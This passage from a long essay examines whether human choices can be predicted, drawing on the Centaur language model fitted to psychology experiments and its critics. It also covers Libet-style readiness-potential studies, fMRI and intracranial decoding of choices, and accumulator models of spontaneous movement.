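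But a trial published in 2021 tested 54 programmes for getting more than 60,000 members of an American gym chain to exercise more, and forecasters, including behavioural scientists, had almost no success at picking out the ones that worked. A crowd can apparently predict that people will work harder for more money, but not which of 54 fairly similar nudges will get them to the gym.

### Thousands of facts about a child

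The Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Matthew Salganik and colleagues published in 2020, tested whether people predict badly because they know too little about one another. The organisers gave 160 research teams nearly 13,000 pieces of information about each of more than 4,000 American families, collected between a child's birth and the age of nine. The teams had to predict six things about the family when the child was fifteen, including the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether the main carer had lost a job.

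The organisers scored the teams on families whose outcomes the teams had not seen. The best models explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and only about 5% in each of the other four outcomes. They did barely better than a simple regression with four expert-chosen predictors. Machine learning has improved a great deal since 2020, but better models can't recover information the surveys didn't collect.

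This result shows that a very long record of someone's circumstances can be a poor guide to particular events years later. It is weaker evidence about action than it may seem, since losing a job is mostly something that happens to a person. Single choices in a well-described situation are much easier to predict.

### Centaur

The most ambitious attempt to predict such choices is Centaur, a model presented in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). The researchers started with Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that Meta had trained on a huge amount of text to predict how a passage continues. They then assembled Psych-101, a dataset of more than 10 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments, all written out in plain English. One record contains instructions to choose repeatedly between two slot machines,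 followed by the participant's choices and the points each one earned. Binz and colleagues trained Llama further on these records to predict each choice from the text before it, without using any brain data.

They then tested Centaur on the 10% of participants they had left out of the training. On each trial the model gives a probability to every option, and its score is

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t$$

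where T is the number of choices and pₜ is the probability the model gave to the option the person actually picked. Lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular experiments 0.56. Raising e to the power of minus the score turns it back into a typical probability, so Centaur gave people's actual choices about 64%, against 57% for the psychologists' models and 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the psychologists' models in all but one of the experiments on which Binz and colleagues could compare them. (By coincidence, Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* also gives a figure of 64%, as Centaur's top accuracy across a series of experiments. That figure is a hit rate from a single game, in which Centaur had to predict other players' moves.)

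Centaur also predicted choices in experiments that were not in its training data. The experiments included a familiar game with a new story about magic carpets, a slot-machine game with three options, and logic questions like those on American law school admission tests.

### Predicting a choice and behaving like a person

Centaur's critics mostly accept that it predicts well, but doubt that it does so in a way that resembles human thought. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, point out that predicting the next choice is easier when all the earlier ones are known. Suppose one slot machine pays out 80% of the time and another 20%, and halfway through they swap. Predicting that the player will repeat their last choice will be right on most trials. But a simulated player that always repeats its last choice will never switch machines, even after the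 swap.

Namazova and colleagues let Centaur play this game by itself, feeding its own choices back into it. Centaur adapted only weakly to the swap, and in some runs not at all. In another game, people explore more when they have more turns left, but Centaur didn't. That finding conflicts with Binz and colleagues' report that Centaur explored about as much as people do in that game and earned about as many points. On a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur did worse than a specialised model both at predicting people's choices and at behaving like them.

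Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, suspected that Centaur was exploiting patterns in the records without understanding the tasks. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and replaced the instructions with an order always to answer "J". A model that followed instructions would have answered "J" every time, but Centaur largely did not, and it still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four tasks. When Liu and Ding left only the list of past choices, Centaur still beat those models on two of the four tasks. It predicted better with the full text, so it was using some of the other information too.

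Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, ran a broader check on eight smaller models they trained in the same way. Across 27 experiments, the models without the instructions kept 84% of their advantage over guessing, but they did worse than guessing when vague phrases such as "a shape" or "some points" replaced what participants saw and were told. Oh and Gobet conclude that the models rely on the content of the experiments, not just on choice histories.

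That seems right for most of the tasks, but the size of the drop is hard to interpret. A model that only lacked information should do about as well as guessing. If it does worse, the cause is probably that the text is unlike anything it was trained on, so the drop is weak evidence of how much the missing words help prediction.

The University of Bristol psychologist Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues ran their own tests of Centaur. The university's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that the model's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from people's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* argues that the model has none of the basic limits of human cognition, and *Not Even Wrong* (2025) describes it as a step towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". Critics consider this a serious fault, and it is one for anyone who wants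 to understand the mind. But a good predictor that contains no recognisable beliefs would be very interesting for the dispute about folk psychology.

### Whether better prediction finds the mechanism

Xie (2026), in *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?*, tested whether a model that predicts choices well also reliably shows how they are made. Nobody knows the true process in real people, so Xie wrote programs that chose by known rules and trained other models to predict their choices. In the clearest case, the program chose among four options based only on the rewards it had received, apart from a little random noise.

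Xie trained the Llama model that underlies Centaur on these choices, and it predicted them well, giving the actual choice a typical probability of 68%, compared with 25% for guessing. A version without access to the rewards still reached 62%, because past choices contain information about the rewards that led to them. Xie then swapped each simulated player's rewards for another player's. Under the program's own rule, the typical probability of the recorded choices dropped from 70% to 9%, because only rewards drove the choices. Under the trained model, it fell only from 68% to 56%. Someone using the trained model to test whether rewards drove the choices would have wrongly concluded that they mattered rather little.

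A simple learning model from psychology predicted less accurately than Llama, but its response to the swap was closer to that of the true process. In a second task, Llama did better on both measures, so simple models are not always more faithful. Accurate prediction doesn't show that a model works like the true process. The same caution applies to decoders trained on brain recordings, which could also rely on whatever happens to accompany a decision.

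In *Post-training makes language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a larger dataset, Psych-201, with about 26 million responses from 208,021 people. They found that Centaur predicted people's responses modestly better than the original Llama on tasks that were new to it. Oh and Gobet (2026) found that all fourteen of their models beat the best untrained model on the kinds of experiment they were trained on, but only three did so on eighteen new ones.

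Binz and colleagues also gave language models each participant's age, gender, nationality, education and, where available, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers. This made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person's responses. The models already had the person's earlier responses from the same session, which may have provided most of the useful information. Still, the result fits the lesson of the Fragile Families Challenge that background facts are a weak guide to what someone will do next.

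### A rival that is not neuroscience

Eliminativists have usually assumed that if anything displaces folk psychology as a predictor, it will be neuroscience. Centaur suggests another possibility. Behavioural data are far cheaper to collect than brain scans, and a program trained on enough of them might predict people better than either their neighbours or their neurons do. That would not give eliminativists what they want. Oh and Gobet say that models like theirs propose no mechanism and explain nothing about how a choice comes about, so they offer no alternative account of what is in people's heads. They suggest using them instead to estimate how predictable behaviour is in a given experiment, which shows how much room a theory has to improve. (Part of what any model misses may be real randomness in the choices.)

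It isn't clear that Centaur has beaten folk psychology, either. Binz and colleagues compared it with psychologists' formal models, not with ordinary people guessing what others would choose. Centaur also depends partly on folk psychology. It learned from human writing, which is full of talk about what people want and think, and researchers have to describe each situation to it in everyday words before it can predict anything.

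Behavioural models can help researchers find explanations in everyday terms. In an experiment described by Binz and colleagues, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts of differing reliability. Centaur predicted the choices better than existing theories did. By studying the cases that only Centaur got right, the researchers found a simple rule that predicted the choices as well as Centaur did. The rule is that people weigh how many experts liked a product against what the most reliable expert thought, which most shoppers could have given as their reason.

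Another result gives reductionists some encouragement. Although Centaur had trained only on choices, its internal activity was better than the original Llama's at predicting fMRI recordings of 94 people playing a game. So learning to predict behaviour may push a model towards some of the distinctions that the brain makes. But predicting the choices themselves did not require brain scans.

To show that brain data add anything, researchers should therefore compare their decoder with a model that has the person's earlier choices, a description of the situation and the person's stated intention. The people Sheeran and Webb describe, who sincerely mean to act and then don't, would make a good test. One of them can give the same questionnaire answer, for the same reasons, as someone who does follow through, and a scan would be worth having if it showed in advance which of the two would act.

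## Can a simple choice be read from the brain before the person decides?

The people Sheeran and Webb describe had already formed intentions, which a questionnaire could record. Before someone has decided, there is no intention to report, so a brain recording that predicted the choice would provide information that no neighbour could get. Neuroscientists have looked for such signals mainly in simple acts, such as bending a wrist or pressing one of two buttons, because volunteers can repeat them dozens of times and need no reason to do them.

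Even a small act involves several decisions, which *There Is No Free Won't* separates into what to do, when to do it and whether to do it at all. The evidence on predicting when someone will press a button differs a good deal from the evidence on predicting which button they will press.

### Libet's clock

The best-known experiment, by the San Francisco physiologist Benjamin Libet and his colleagues, is about the timing of a choice. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act* (Libet, Gleason and colleagues, 1983), a handful of college students each sat in a reclining chair about two metres from a small round screen. A spot of light circled the edge of the screen like the second hand of a clock, but took 2.56 seconds to go round. The student looked at the centre, let the spot go round once, and then flicked the fingers or wrist of the right hand whenever they felt like it. The researchers encouraged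 them to let the urge come by itself, without planning.

A few seconds after each movement, the student reported where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the forearm recorded when the muscle became active, and electrodes on the scalp recorded the EEG. Libet and colleagues were interested in the readiness potential, which Kornhuber and Deecke had discovered in 1965. It is a slow build-up of negative voltage that begins a second or more before people move of their own accord. Libet's group could not measure it reliably in a single trial, so they averaged 40 movements at a time, aligning the recordings to the moment the muscle became active.

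Five students gave usable data. On average, they reported wanting to move about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. In sets of 40 movements that had all felt spontaneous, the main part of the readiness potential usually began about 550 milliseconds before the movement, or about 350 milliseconds before the reported urge. When a student had planned some of the movements in advance, this part began about a second before the movement. Libet and colleagues concluded that the brain can begin a voluntary act before the person is aware of deciding to act.

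They also checked how accurately people could use the clock. In some sessions the students reported when they felt a weak pulse on the hand, delivered at random times, and placed it 47 milliseconds too early on average. Correcting for this error moves the urge closer to the movement and so widens the gap. In other sessions they reported when they had moved, and their answers averaged 86 milliseconds before any muscle activity. The reports are clearly unreliable at the scale of tens of milliseconds, but only a much larger error could close a gap of 350 milliseconds.

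A more serious problem is that Libet and colleagues only looked back from movements that had already happened. To predict a movement, they would have needed to know how often the same build-up occurs when no movement follows, and their recordings could not show that. In *Do We Have Free Will?* (1999), Libet argued that a person could still cancel, or "veto", an act after the build-up had begun, and that this left a role for conscious control.

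### Which button, which turn, which hand

Brain-imaging researchers later tried to predict which of two acts a person would choose. Soon, Brass and colleagues (2008), in *Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain*, had volunteers in an fMRI scanner watch letters that changed every half-second. When they felt the urge, the volunteers chose a left or right button and pressed it at once. Then they picked out the letter that had been on the screen when they decided. They waited 21.6 seconds on average before pressing and dated 88.6% of their decisions to the last second before the press.

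The researchers trained classifiers on activity in small patches of the brain at successive time points. Seven seconds before the reported decision, patterns in the frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, predicted which button a person would press. Because blood flow responds slowly to neural activity, the activity behind those patterns may have occurred up to ten seconds before the reported decision. A region near the midline towards the back of the brain was also predictive. Neither region became more active overall during this period. Only the fine pattern of activity differed between left and right presses, which may be why earlier researchers had missed the signal.

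Seven seconds is too long for errors in reporting the moment of decision to explain this result, as they might explain part of Libet's. But the early predictions were right at most about 60% of the time, which amounts to only about 0.03 bit of information about the choice. Soon and colleagues describe the regions as preparing the decision, though the same accuracy would fit a slight leaning towards one option, which the person might or might not follow when deciding.

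Perez, Mukamel and colleagues (2015), in *Preconscious Prediction of a Driver's Decision Using Intracranial Recordings*, reported much better accuracy. Six patients with epilepsy, who already had electrodes on the surface of their brains, played a driving game. The car drove itself, and when a junction came into view, the patient had about twelve seconds to decide whether to turn left or right. Arrows showing which key meant left appeared only when the car reached the junction, so the patient could not prepare a particular finger movement while deciding. Afterwards, the patient used an on-screen clock to report when they had decided.

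For each patient, the researchers tried to predict the turn from each half-second of the six seconds before the reported decision. Every patient had at least one half-second in which the predictions beat chance. Accuracy in each patient's best half-second ranged from 64.3% to 82.4%, and the earliest half-second that beat chance came 1 to 5.5 seconds before the decision, depending on the patient. The best and earliest half-seconds may differ, so these figures don't show that anyone's turn could be predicted with 82% accuracy 5.5 seconds ahead. Each patient completed only 36 to 67 trials, and choosing the best of twelve periods tends to overstate accuracy.

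Patients also had time to start favouring one side before the predictions first beat chance. They reported deciding about six seconds after the junction came into view, and in the typical patient the predictions first beat chance 4.5 seconds before the decision. By then, on an average trial, the junction had been in view for about a second and a half. Perez and colleagues accept that patients may have reported when they became confident of a decision rather than when they first became aware of it. They also did not record eye movements, and a driver who is about to turn left may look left first.

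People who try to choose at random often fall into patterns, so their past choices could predict the next one without any brain data. The researchers ruled out this explanation for their results by testing a classifier that used only the previous one or two turns. It was right about 55% of the time, which was not reliably better than chance for any patient.

A prediction made before the event is more convincing. In *Predicting Action Content On-Line and in Real Time before Action Onset*, Maoz, Ye and colleagues (2012) predicted the choices of two epilepsy patients as they played a game against an experimenter for money. After a five-second countdown, each player had to raise one hand. The patient won ten cents from the experimenter if they raised different hands and lost ten cents if they raised the same one. Half a second before the signal to move, a computer predicted the patient's choice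 from electrodes in the brain, then played a tone in one of the experimenter's ears to show which hand to raise.

The predictions were right 72% of the time for one patient and 63% for the other. At the average of 68%, the experimenter would win about 3.6 cents a round against an opponent whose choices were otherwise unpredictable. The researchers later ran a faster version on stored recordings from seven patients. It was right 83% of the time when it predicted just before the signal, and about 65% of the time when it predicted more than four seconds earlier. When the program skipped the 30% of trials with the least certain predictions, it got 92% of the rest right.

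This is the strongest evidence that recordings can predict which of two simple acts a person will perform. But the countdown set the time of the movement, so the computer only had to predict which hand the patient would use. Nobody asked the patients when they decided. If a patient settled on "left" with three seconds to go, reading that intention during the rest of the countdown would be more like what Haynes and colleagues did with adding and subtracting than like predicting a decision before the patient made it.

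### Single neurons and the moment of the urge

Fried, Mukamel and Kreiman (2011), in *Internally Generated Preactivation of Single Neurons in Human Medial Frontal Cortex*, returned to the question of timing with far better recordings than Libet's. Twelve epilepsy patients with fine wires in their brains did his clock task, pressing a key with the right index finger. The wires picked up 1,019 neurons or small clusters of neurons, 760 of them in the medial frontal lobe, on the inner surface of the front of the brain. In the last 400 milliseconds before the reported urge, 17% of the medial frontal ones fired faster or slower than before, and more joined in as the urge approached.

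The researchers then trained a classifier to distinguish this activity from activity earlier in the same trial. They used 256 neurons from the supplementary motor area, which helps to prepare movements and is probably the main source of the readiness potential. The classifier was right more than 80% of the time 700 milliseconds before the reported urge. It could also estimate when the urge would come, though its estimates were on average 152 milliseconds too early, with a standard deviation of 370 milliseconds. Three more patients chose which hand to use as well as when to move, and the activity of their neurons predicted the hand well above chance.

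The 256 neurons came from different patients and sessions, but the analysis treated them as if they had been recorded together. In one session with 37 neurons recorded at once, accuracy was 73% half a second before the urge. A more important limitation is that Fried and colleagues compared activity just before an urge with activity a second or two earlier, always in trials that ended in a movement. Their 80% accuracy shows that the neurons' activity changed as the urge approached, but not how often the same change occurs when no urge follows.

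### A smooth ramp made of noise

*An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement* (Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene, 2012) offered a new explanation of the readiness potential that changed how many researchers think about all of these results. Volunteers in Libet's experiment get no outside cue to move, and the instructions forbid them to plan. Schurger and colleagues reasoned that the volunteers might therefore bring their motor system close to the point of moving and wait for random fluctuations in the brain to trigger the movement.

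The model is a leaky version of the accumulator that explains monkeys' judgements about moving dots. In each small step of time Δt, the level of activity x changes according to

$$x_{t+\Delta t} = x_t + (I - kx_t)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi_t\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

Here I is a weak, constant push from knowing that one ought to move sooner or later. The leak k drains x faster the higher x gets. The noise ξ is a new random number at every step, and c sets its size. The person moves when x reaches a threshold θ.

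Without noise, the level would settle at I/k, where the push and the leak balance. If I = 0.11, k = 0.5 per second and c = 0.1, that value is 0.22, and noise makes the level wander around it with a standard deviation of c/√(2k), or 0.1. With a threshold of 0.3, the push alone will never raise the level far enough, but an ordinary run of upward noise will carry it the rest of the way, usually within several seconds.

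Now suppose a researcher collects many moments when the level stood at the threshold and averages what came before each of them. *Nonstationary Stochastic Dynamics Underlie Spontaneous Transitions between Active and Inactive Behavioral States* identifies the model as an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck process, a standard description of something that jitters at random while a steady force pulls it back to a resting value. Such a process, once it has settled down, looks statistically the same run backwards as forwards. After a high value it drifts back to rest, quickly at first and then more slowly, so on average it must have climbed to that value along the mirror image of the same curve. The average level s seconds before the threshold is therefore

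$$\bar{x}(-s) = \frac{I}{k} + \left(\theta - \frac{I}{k}\right)e^{-ks}$$

With the numbers above, the average is 0.23 four seconds before, 0.25 two seconds before, 0.27 one second before and 0.30 at the threshold. It is a smooth, accelerating ramp several seconds long, although no single trace contains one and nothing happened four seconds before to start it. The researcher produced it by choosing the moments when the noise happened to be high. (The formula is slightly too simple for the full model, in which the trial ends the first time the level reaches the threshold. All the earlier values must then lie below it, which makes the last part of the climb steeper.)

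To test the model, Schurger and colleagues had volunteers repeat Libet's task, then chose the threshold, push and leak that best fitted how long the volunteers waited before moving. With those values and no further adjustment, the model's averaged traces closely matched the shape of the readiness potential from three seconds to 0.15 seconds before the movement (r² = 0.96). Nearby values fitted less well.

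A second experiment tested a prediction that does not follow from the older view. The volunteers did the same task, but on some trials they had to press the button as soon as they heard a click. If activity constantly drifts toward and away from the threshold, people should respond fastest when the click comes while activity is close to it. In the half-second before the click, the voltage was more negative for the fastest third of responses than for the slowest third. The volunteers could not foresee the click, so they can't have been preparing for it.

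On this account the brain decides when the level crosses the threshold, about 150 milliseconds before the movement, rather than when the readiness potential begins. The volunteers in this experiment reported their urge 152 milliseconds before the movement. So Libet's gap may be the time from the start of a drift that happened to end in a movement to the urge.

The accumulator model treats the noise at each step as independent, which is unrealistic because noise in the brain is correlated over time. Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, studied a version with correlated noise. Researchers still dispute what the readiness potential is (*Probing for intentions*). Some evidence favours a real process of preparation. For example, the EEG becomes more alike from trial to trial before a self-initiated act than before a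 cued one. An accumulator model can reproduce this pattern, but only with the extra assumption that the noise shrinks beforehand. Fong and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that the potential reflects a late gate on movement.

### When a classifier predicts what cannot be predicted

Like averaging, classifiers pick out moments with hindsight whenever researchers align their data on an event. *Predict or classify* (Rusconi and Valleriani, 2016) used a simulation to show how badly this can mislead. In it, a person wanders at random in a room, one step left or right at a time. Each end wall has a light with a button, which the walker presses on reaching the wall. The power is nearly always off and comes on at random moments, regardless of where the walker is. A light flashes only if the walker presses its button while the power is on.

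Nobody can predict which light will flash next. Seeing the walker near the left wall doesn't help, because it will almost certainly wander all over the room many times before the power next comes on. Rusconi and Valleriani proved that the walker's position at any moment gives no information about the next flash.

Then they analysed the simulated data as neuroscientists analyse brain recordings. They aligned the stretches of wandering before each flash and trained a classifier of the kind Soon and colleagues used to tell "left" from "right". It beat chance many steps before the flash and reached 100% at the end. This happened because every stretch it was given ended in a flash, and a walker about to trigger the left light must already be near the left wall. When the simulated walker could jump anywhere in the room in a single step, the classifier stayed at 50% throughout. The false prediction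 therefore came from slow movement combined with hindsight. Brain signals are often slow too, so the same analysis could produce false predictions from them.

I don't think the simulation explains away Soon and colleagues' result. Its accuracy rises steadily towards the event, whereas the information in one frontal region in their study was already at its peak at the earliest point they examined. But the simulation does show that above-chance classification before a decision is not enough to establish a forecast. Maoz and colleagues' betting game avoids this problem because the experimenter knew when the patient would move from the countdown, not from the movement itself.

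### The slideshow experiment

The obvious remedy is to record people who are waiting but don't move. Jeay-Bizot and colleagues (2026), in *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement*, an eLife preprint published with its reviews, did this by showing people photographs of landscapes and flowers. Before each photograph, the word "manual" or "automatic" appeared on the screen. On manual trials, people looked at the photograph for at least about three seconds, then pressed a button whenever they wanted to go on. On automatic trials, the next slide came by itself, after a delay drawn at random from that person's earlier waiting times. Both kinds of trial therefore lasted about equally long and ended with the same change on the screen, but only the manual trials ended with a movement.

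Fifteen people contributed EEG data, from 350 to 1,400 trials each. The averages showed the familiar early ramp, which began 1.13, 0.77 or 0.53 seconds before the button press, depending on the method for finding its start. A weaker ramp also appeared before many of the automatic slide changes, which suggests that part of the ramp comes from waiting for something to happen.

The researchers then slid a half-second window along the recordings and trained a classifier at each position to tell manual trials from automatic ones. They scored it by its chance of picking the manual trial from a pair with one of each kind, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The score stayed close to 0.5 for most of the time before the press, rose abruptly about 100 milliseconds before it, and reached 0.87 just after the press. Results were similar for three people who did a version of Libet's original task.

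For comparison, the researchers analysed the same recordings as Fried and colleagues had, by testing each window against an earlier window from the same trial. This time the classifier seemed to detect the coming movement one to two seconds sooner. It did so even on simulated noise, which contained no movements. Two samples of a slowly wandering signal differ more the further apart they are in time, and a classifier can learn that difference.

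Jeay-Bizot and colleagues illustrate the point with dieting. People who start a diet have on average been gaining weight, so a graph of their weight aligned to the first day of the diet would show a rise for months beforehand. But nobody decided to diet on the day the rise began, and many people gain weight without dieting. The early ramp in the EEG may likewise make a movement more likely without being a decision to move.

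The two reviewers praised the control condition but doubted some of the conclusion. One objected that the claim depends on a null result. The classifier could obviously detect the strong signals around a button press, but it may have missed weak ones half a second before, and with fifteen people the score looked slightly above 0.5 at some earlier points. The researchers attributed this early rise to a few unusual participants, which implies that some people may be predictable earlier. The reviewer also criticised how the team had processed the EEG, which may have left avoidable noise in the data. These objections seem right to me. The experiment shows that early EEG activity predicts movement poorly, but it can't rule out some predictive value, and the researchers themselves accept that single neurons might carry an earlier commitment.

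The reviewer also objects that the classifier's score at 100 milliseconds before the press depends on the preceding half-second of recording, so the useful information might have come from early in that window. This objection seems weaker, because a window that ends slightly sooner contains nearly all the same data, yet the classifier scored close to chance on it. The information that raised the score must have come from the last part of the window.

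The second reviewer pointed out that manual and automatic trials differ in whether the person moves, so the experiment concerns movements rather than intentions and leaves open how the early activity relates to either. This does limit what the experiment shows about Libet's claim, which was about conscious intention. The experiment tests only his assumption that a decision has been made once the ramp begins.

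In *From intention to action*, a doctoral dissertation that includes this experiment and three others, Jeay-Bizot (2026) concludes more broadly that neuroscientists have yet to show that decisions are present in brain data before people are aware of them. Another of its studies found that the usual way of correcting EEG recordings, by subtracting the level at some earlier time, can change when the early signals seem to begin. A further study estimated when intentions begin by testing how easily suggestion could influence people's reports, and placed that moment closer to the start of the neural signals than the usual reports do. If that result holds up, it also accounts for some of Libet's gap, because people may begin to intend earlier than they say.

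### Choices that matter

These experiments all involved choices that people had no reason to make one way or the other. Libet's students didn't care when they moved, and the drivers in the simulator gained nothing by turning left. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues, 2019) compared such arbitrary choices with deliberate ones. Volunteers repeatedly chose between two charities. On some trials their choice could decide which charity received a $1,000 donation, and on others it made no difference to the money. The movements were the same, but the readiness potential appeared only before the arbitrary choices.

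This fits Schurger and colleagues' model well. When nothing favours one moment or one option, neural noise settles the choice, and averaging the recordings backwards from the movement turns that noise into a ramp. Noise matters much less when someone has a reason to prefer one charity, because the reason settles the choice. The readiness potential, on which Libet's argument depends, may not occur before the sort of decisions people usually have in mind when they ask whether the brain decides first. Its absence before the deliberate choices does not mean that no brain activity preceded them.

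The difference also limits what these experiments could do to folk psychology. Folk psychology does not imply that anyone could predict when a man in a laboratory will next bend his wrist, because he has no reason to bend it at one moment rather than another. If brain recordings predict such acts slightly better than chance, they do so where beliefs and desires offer almost no help. But someone who knows that a volunteer's sister works for one of the two charities could make a good guess, without any recording, about which one the volunteer will pick when the choice matters.

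### Does the brain decide first?

The evidence that brain activity shows when people will move before they decide to has become much weaker since 1983. The readiness potential does begin before the reported urge, but it often builds up without a movement following, so it is a poor sign of a decision. With a proper control, EEG can distinguish a coming movement from waiting only in about the last tenth of a second before the movement, after most people say they felt the urge. The neurons that Fried and colleagues recorded might still give a longer warning, but testing this would require repeating their analysis with stretches of waiting that did not end in a key press.

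There is also the matter of what happens when a prediction succeeds. In an experiment by Matthias Schultze-Kraft and colleagues in 2016, a computer detected upcoming movements from the EEG in real time and people tried to stop themselves. They could do so until about 200 milliseconds before the movement began. A forecast that the person can still prove wrong describes a tendency, whatever its accuracy. (Libet would have credited the person's conscious veto, but *There Is No Free Won't* reports that earlier brain activity also predicts decisions to hold back.)

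The evidence for predicting which option people will choose holds up better. Soon and colleagues found a small amount of information about the choice several seconds ahead, Perez and colleagues found more in a few patients, and Maoz and colleagues' computer used real predictions to beat its opponents. However, one study in Jeay-Bizot's dissertation found that early signals before choices that felt spontaneous carried no specific information about the outcome. Even if the earlier results are correct, I think predicting a choice between two buttons with 60% accuracy is better evidence of a leaning than of a finished decision. Someone who had already settled on the left button ten seconds earlier should press it nearly every time. But a scanner as coarse as today's might still read that settled choice correctly only 60% of the time, so accuracy alone can't distinguish a weak leaning from a firm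 decision that was poorly measured.

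## Predicting deliberate choices and intended movements from brain recordings

When a choice matters to someone, a neighbour who knows their reasons can often guess what they will do without a brain decoder. Neuroscientists have recently begun to record brain activity from inside the skull during such choices, mostly while patients gamble for points or money.

### Treasure and bombs

Clara Starkweather, a neurosurgeon in training at the University of California, San Francisco, designed a video game in which the player walks through a dungeon collecting rubies. According to Nautilus' *How Your Brain See-Saws between Risk and Reward* (2026), each hallway contains treasure chests and lit bombs, and the player decides whether to go down it or move on to the next. The player loses a point if a bomb explodes, but some bombs don't go off. Six patients with epilepsy or a psychiatric illness played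 the game. Surgeons had already placed electrodes in their orbitofrontal cortex, an area just above the eye sockets that is involved in weighing gains against losses. Starkweather and her colleagues published the results in *Nature Neuroscience* in September 2026.

Before a player took a risk, activity rose in the part of this area nearer the midline and fell in the outer part, and the reverse happened before a refusal. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for the size of the reward and the possible loss. The activity flipped between a "go" pattern and an "avoid" pattern rather than drifting steadily towards one choice. Each pattern lasted about 72 milliseconds on average, and the flips were more frequent when the choice was hard. According to a Russian news report, SecurityLab's *Оказывается, наш мозг спорит сам с собой перед рискованным выбором* (2026), a model predicted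 the choices from these signals with an average accuracy of 65.5%, and was most accurate in the last 600 milliseconds before the player responded.

If players take the risk about half the time, predicting their choices with 65.5% accuracy provides 0.07 bit of information per choice. UCSF's announcement, *Brain Activity Can Predict a Risky Decision Before It's Made* (2026), may also overstate how far ahead the prediction comes. The researchers counted back from the player's response, but the player may have decided earlier.

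The flipping may partly explain the modest accuracy. At 72 milliseconds each, about eight states fit into the last 600 milliseconds. If a hard choice is still going back and forth half a second before the response, even a perfect recording at that moment could not show the final choice. The other possible reason is that a few electrodes in one area pick up only part of the relevant activity. Better recordings would help with this second problem but not much with the first.

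Anyone who can see the hallway can predict that a player will enter one full of treasure with no bombs, so the recording is useful mainly in hallways where treasure and bombs are balanced. The signals differed even after the researchers allowed for reward and loss, so they probably contain some information that a spectator lacks, but an average over easy and hard hallways doesn't show how much.

### Money now or later

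Gill, Omidbeigi and colleagues (2025), in *Multiregional representations of intertemporal decision making in human single neurons*, reported higher accuracy. They asked nine epilepsy patients to choose repeatedly between $10 after a delay and a smaller sum at once. Psychologists usually describe such choices with a formula in which the value today of $10 after a delay of D days is

$$V = \frac{10}{1+kD}$$

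and k measures the person's impatience. If k is 0.01, then $10 in thirty days is worth $7.69 now, so the person should turn down $7 today and accept $9. Gill and colleagues worked out each patient's rate of discounting from their choices. Patients took longer to choose when the two options were within about a dollar of each other in value to them.

The researchers recorded 193 neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, amygdala and hippocampus. Even at its most predictive moment, a single neuron's activity predicted the choice only 58% to 60% of the time on average. Combining the informative neurons in each region raised accuracy to 78% for the orbitofrontal cortex, 72.6% for the amygdala and 73.8% for the hippocampus.

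Those figures also need some discounting. As in Fried and colleagues' study of the urge to move, the neurons came from different patients and the analysis treated them as parts of one brain, so 78% is not the accuracy for any one person's choices. The researchers used only neurons that had passed a test for predicting choice, each in the half-second when it predicted best. If the same trials were used both to select the neurons and to test the decoder, the reported accuracy is too high.

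The formula is a serious alternative to a decoder. It needs only a few of the person's earlier choices, and it is close to folk psychology because it describes how much someone wants money and dislikes waiting. A decoder would be most useful for choices between almost equally attractive options, where the formula's predictions are least certain.

### Signals of wanting and expecting

Other recent recordings show where information about a risky choice appears in the brain. *Distributed Intracranial Activity Underlying Human Decision-making Behavior*, a 2025 study of neurosurgical patients playing a decision game, found information about the choice in every region it examined, and this information appeared later than information about the odds and the risk. *High-frequency broadband activity in a distributed set of regions encodes subjective value* (Ma, 2026) found that the value of an option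 to the chooser appears mainly in the side of the frontal lobe, while the difficulty of the choice appears more strongly in the insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and in part of the temporal lobe. Odds and value are fairly close to what a person believes and wants, as a reductionist would hope.

*Neural dynamics encoding risky choices during deliberation* reports that while people deliberate over a gamble, the brain patterns that lead to the two choices overlap at first and separate as the choice approaches. They do not separate in this way when neither option is risky.

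The same brain region can give different signals in different games. In *Reward circuit local field potential modulations precede risk taking*, Hughes, Qian and colleagues (2025) had eleven epilepsy patients bet $5 or $20 on whether a hidden playing card was higher or lower than a visible one. Before riskier bets, low- and medium-frequency rhythms grew stronger in the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex, where Starkweather's team saw activity fall before a risk. These results don't necessarily conflict, since slow rhythms and local firing often move in opposite directions. But a decoder trained on the dungeon game might well fail on the card game.

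Stimulation gives better evidence that these signals matter. In *Neuromodulation of risk preferences encoded in human orbitofrontal cortex activity*, Skular, Jin and colleagues (2025) found that rhythms in this area reflect lasting individual differences in taste for risk, and that stimulation made people more cautious.

### Staying or switching

In *Prefrontal scaling of reward prediction error readout gates reinforcement-derived adaptive behavior*, Sang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had humans and macaques choose repeatedly between two options, and the better option changed from time to time. They used fMRI to measure the brain's response to each outcome, concentrating on areas that track reward prediction error, the difference between the reward expected and the reward received. A classifier then used this response to predict whether the chooser would stay with the same option or switch.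 It was right 69.0% of the time for humans and 63.8% for macaques, compared with 52.1% and 49.4% with shuffled labels.

These results are well above chance, but an observer without a scanner could do better in at least one version of the task. When the right option always paid and the wrong one never did, an unrewarded choice meant that the options had swapped, and people switched after 96% of such choices. Someone watching the screen could therefore predict their next choice nearly every time. The classifier had to detect from blood flow roughly what the observer could see, namely whether the last choice had paid.

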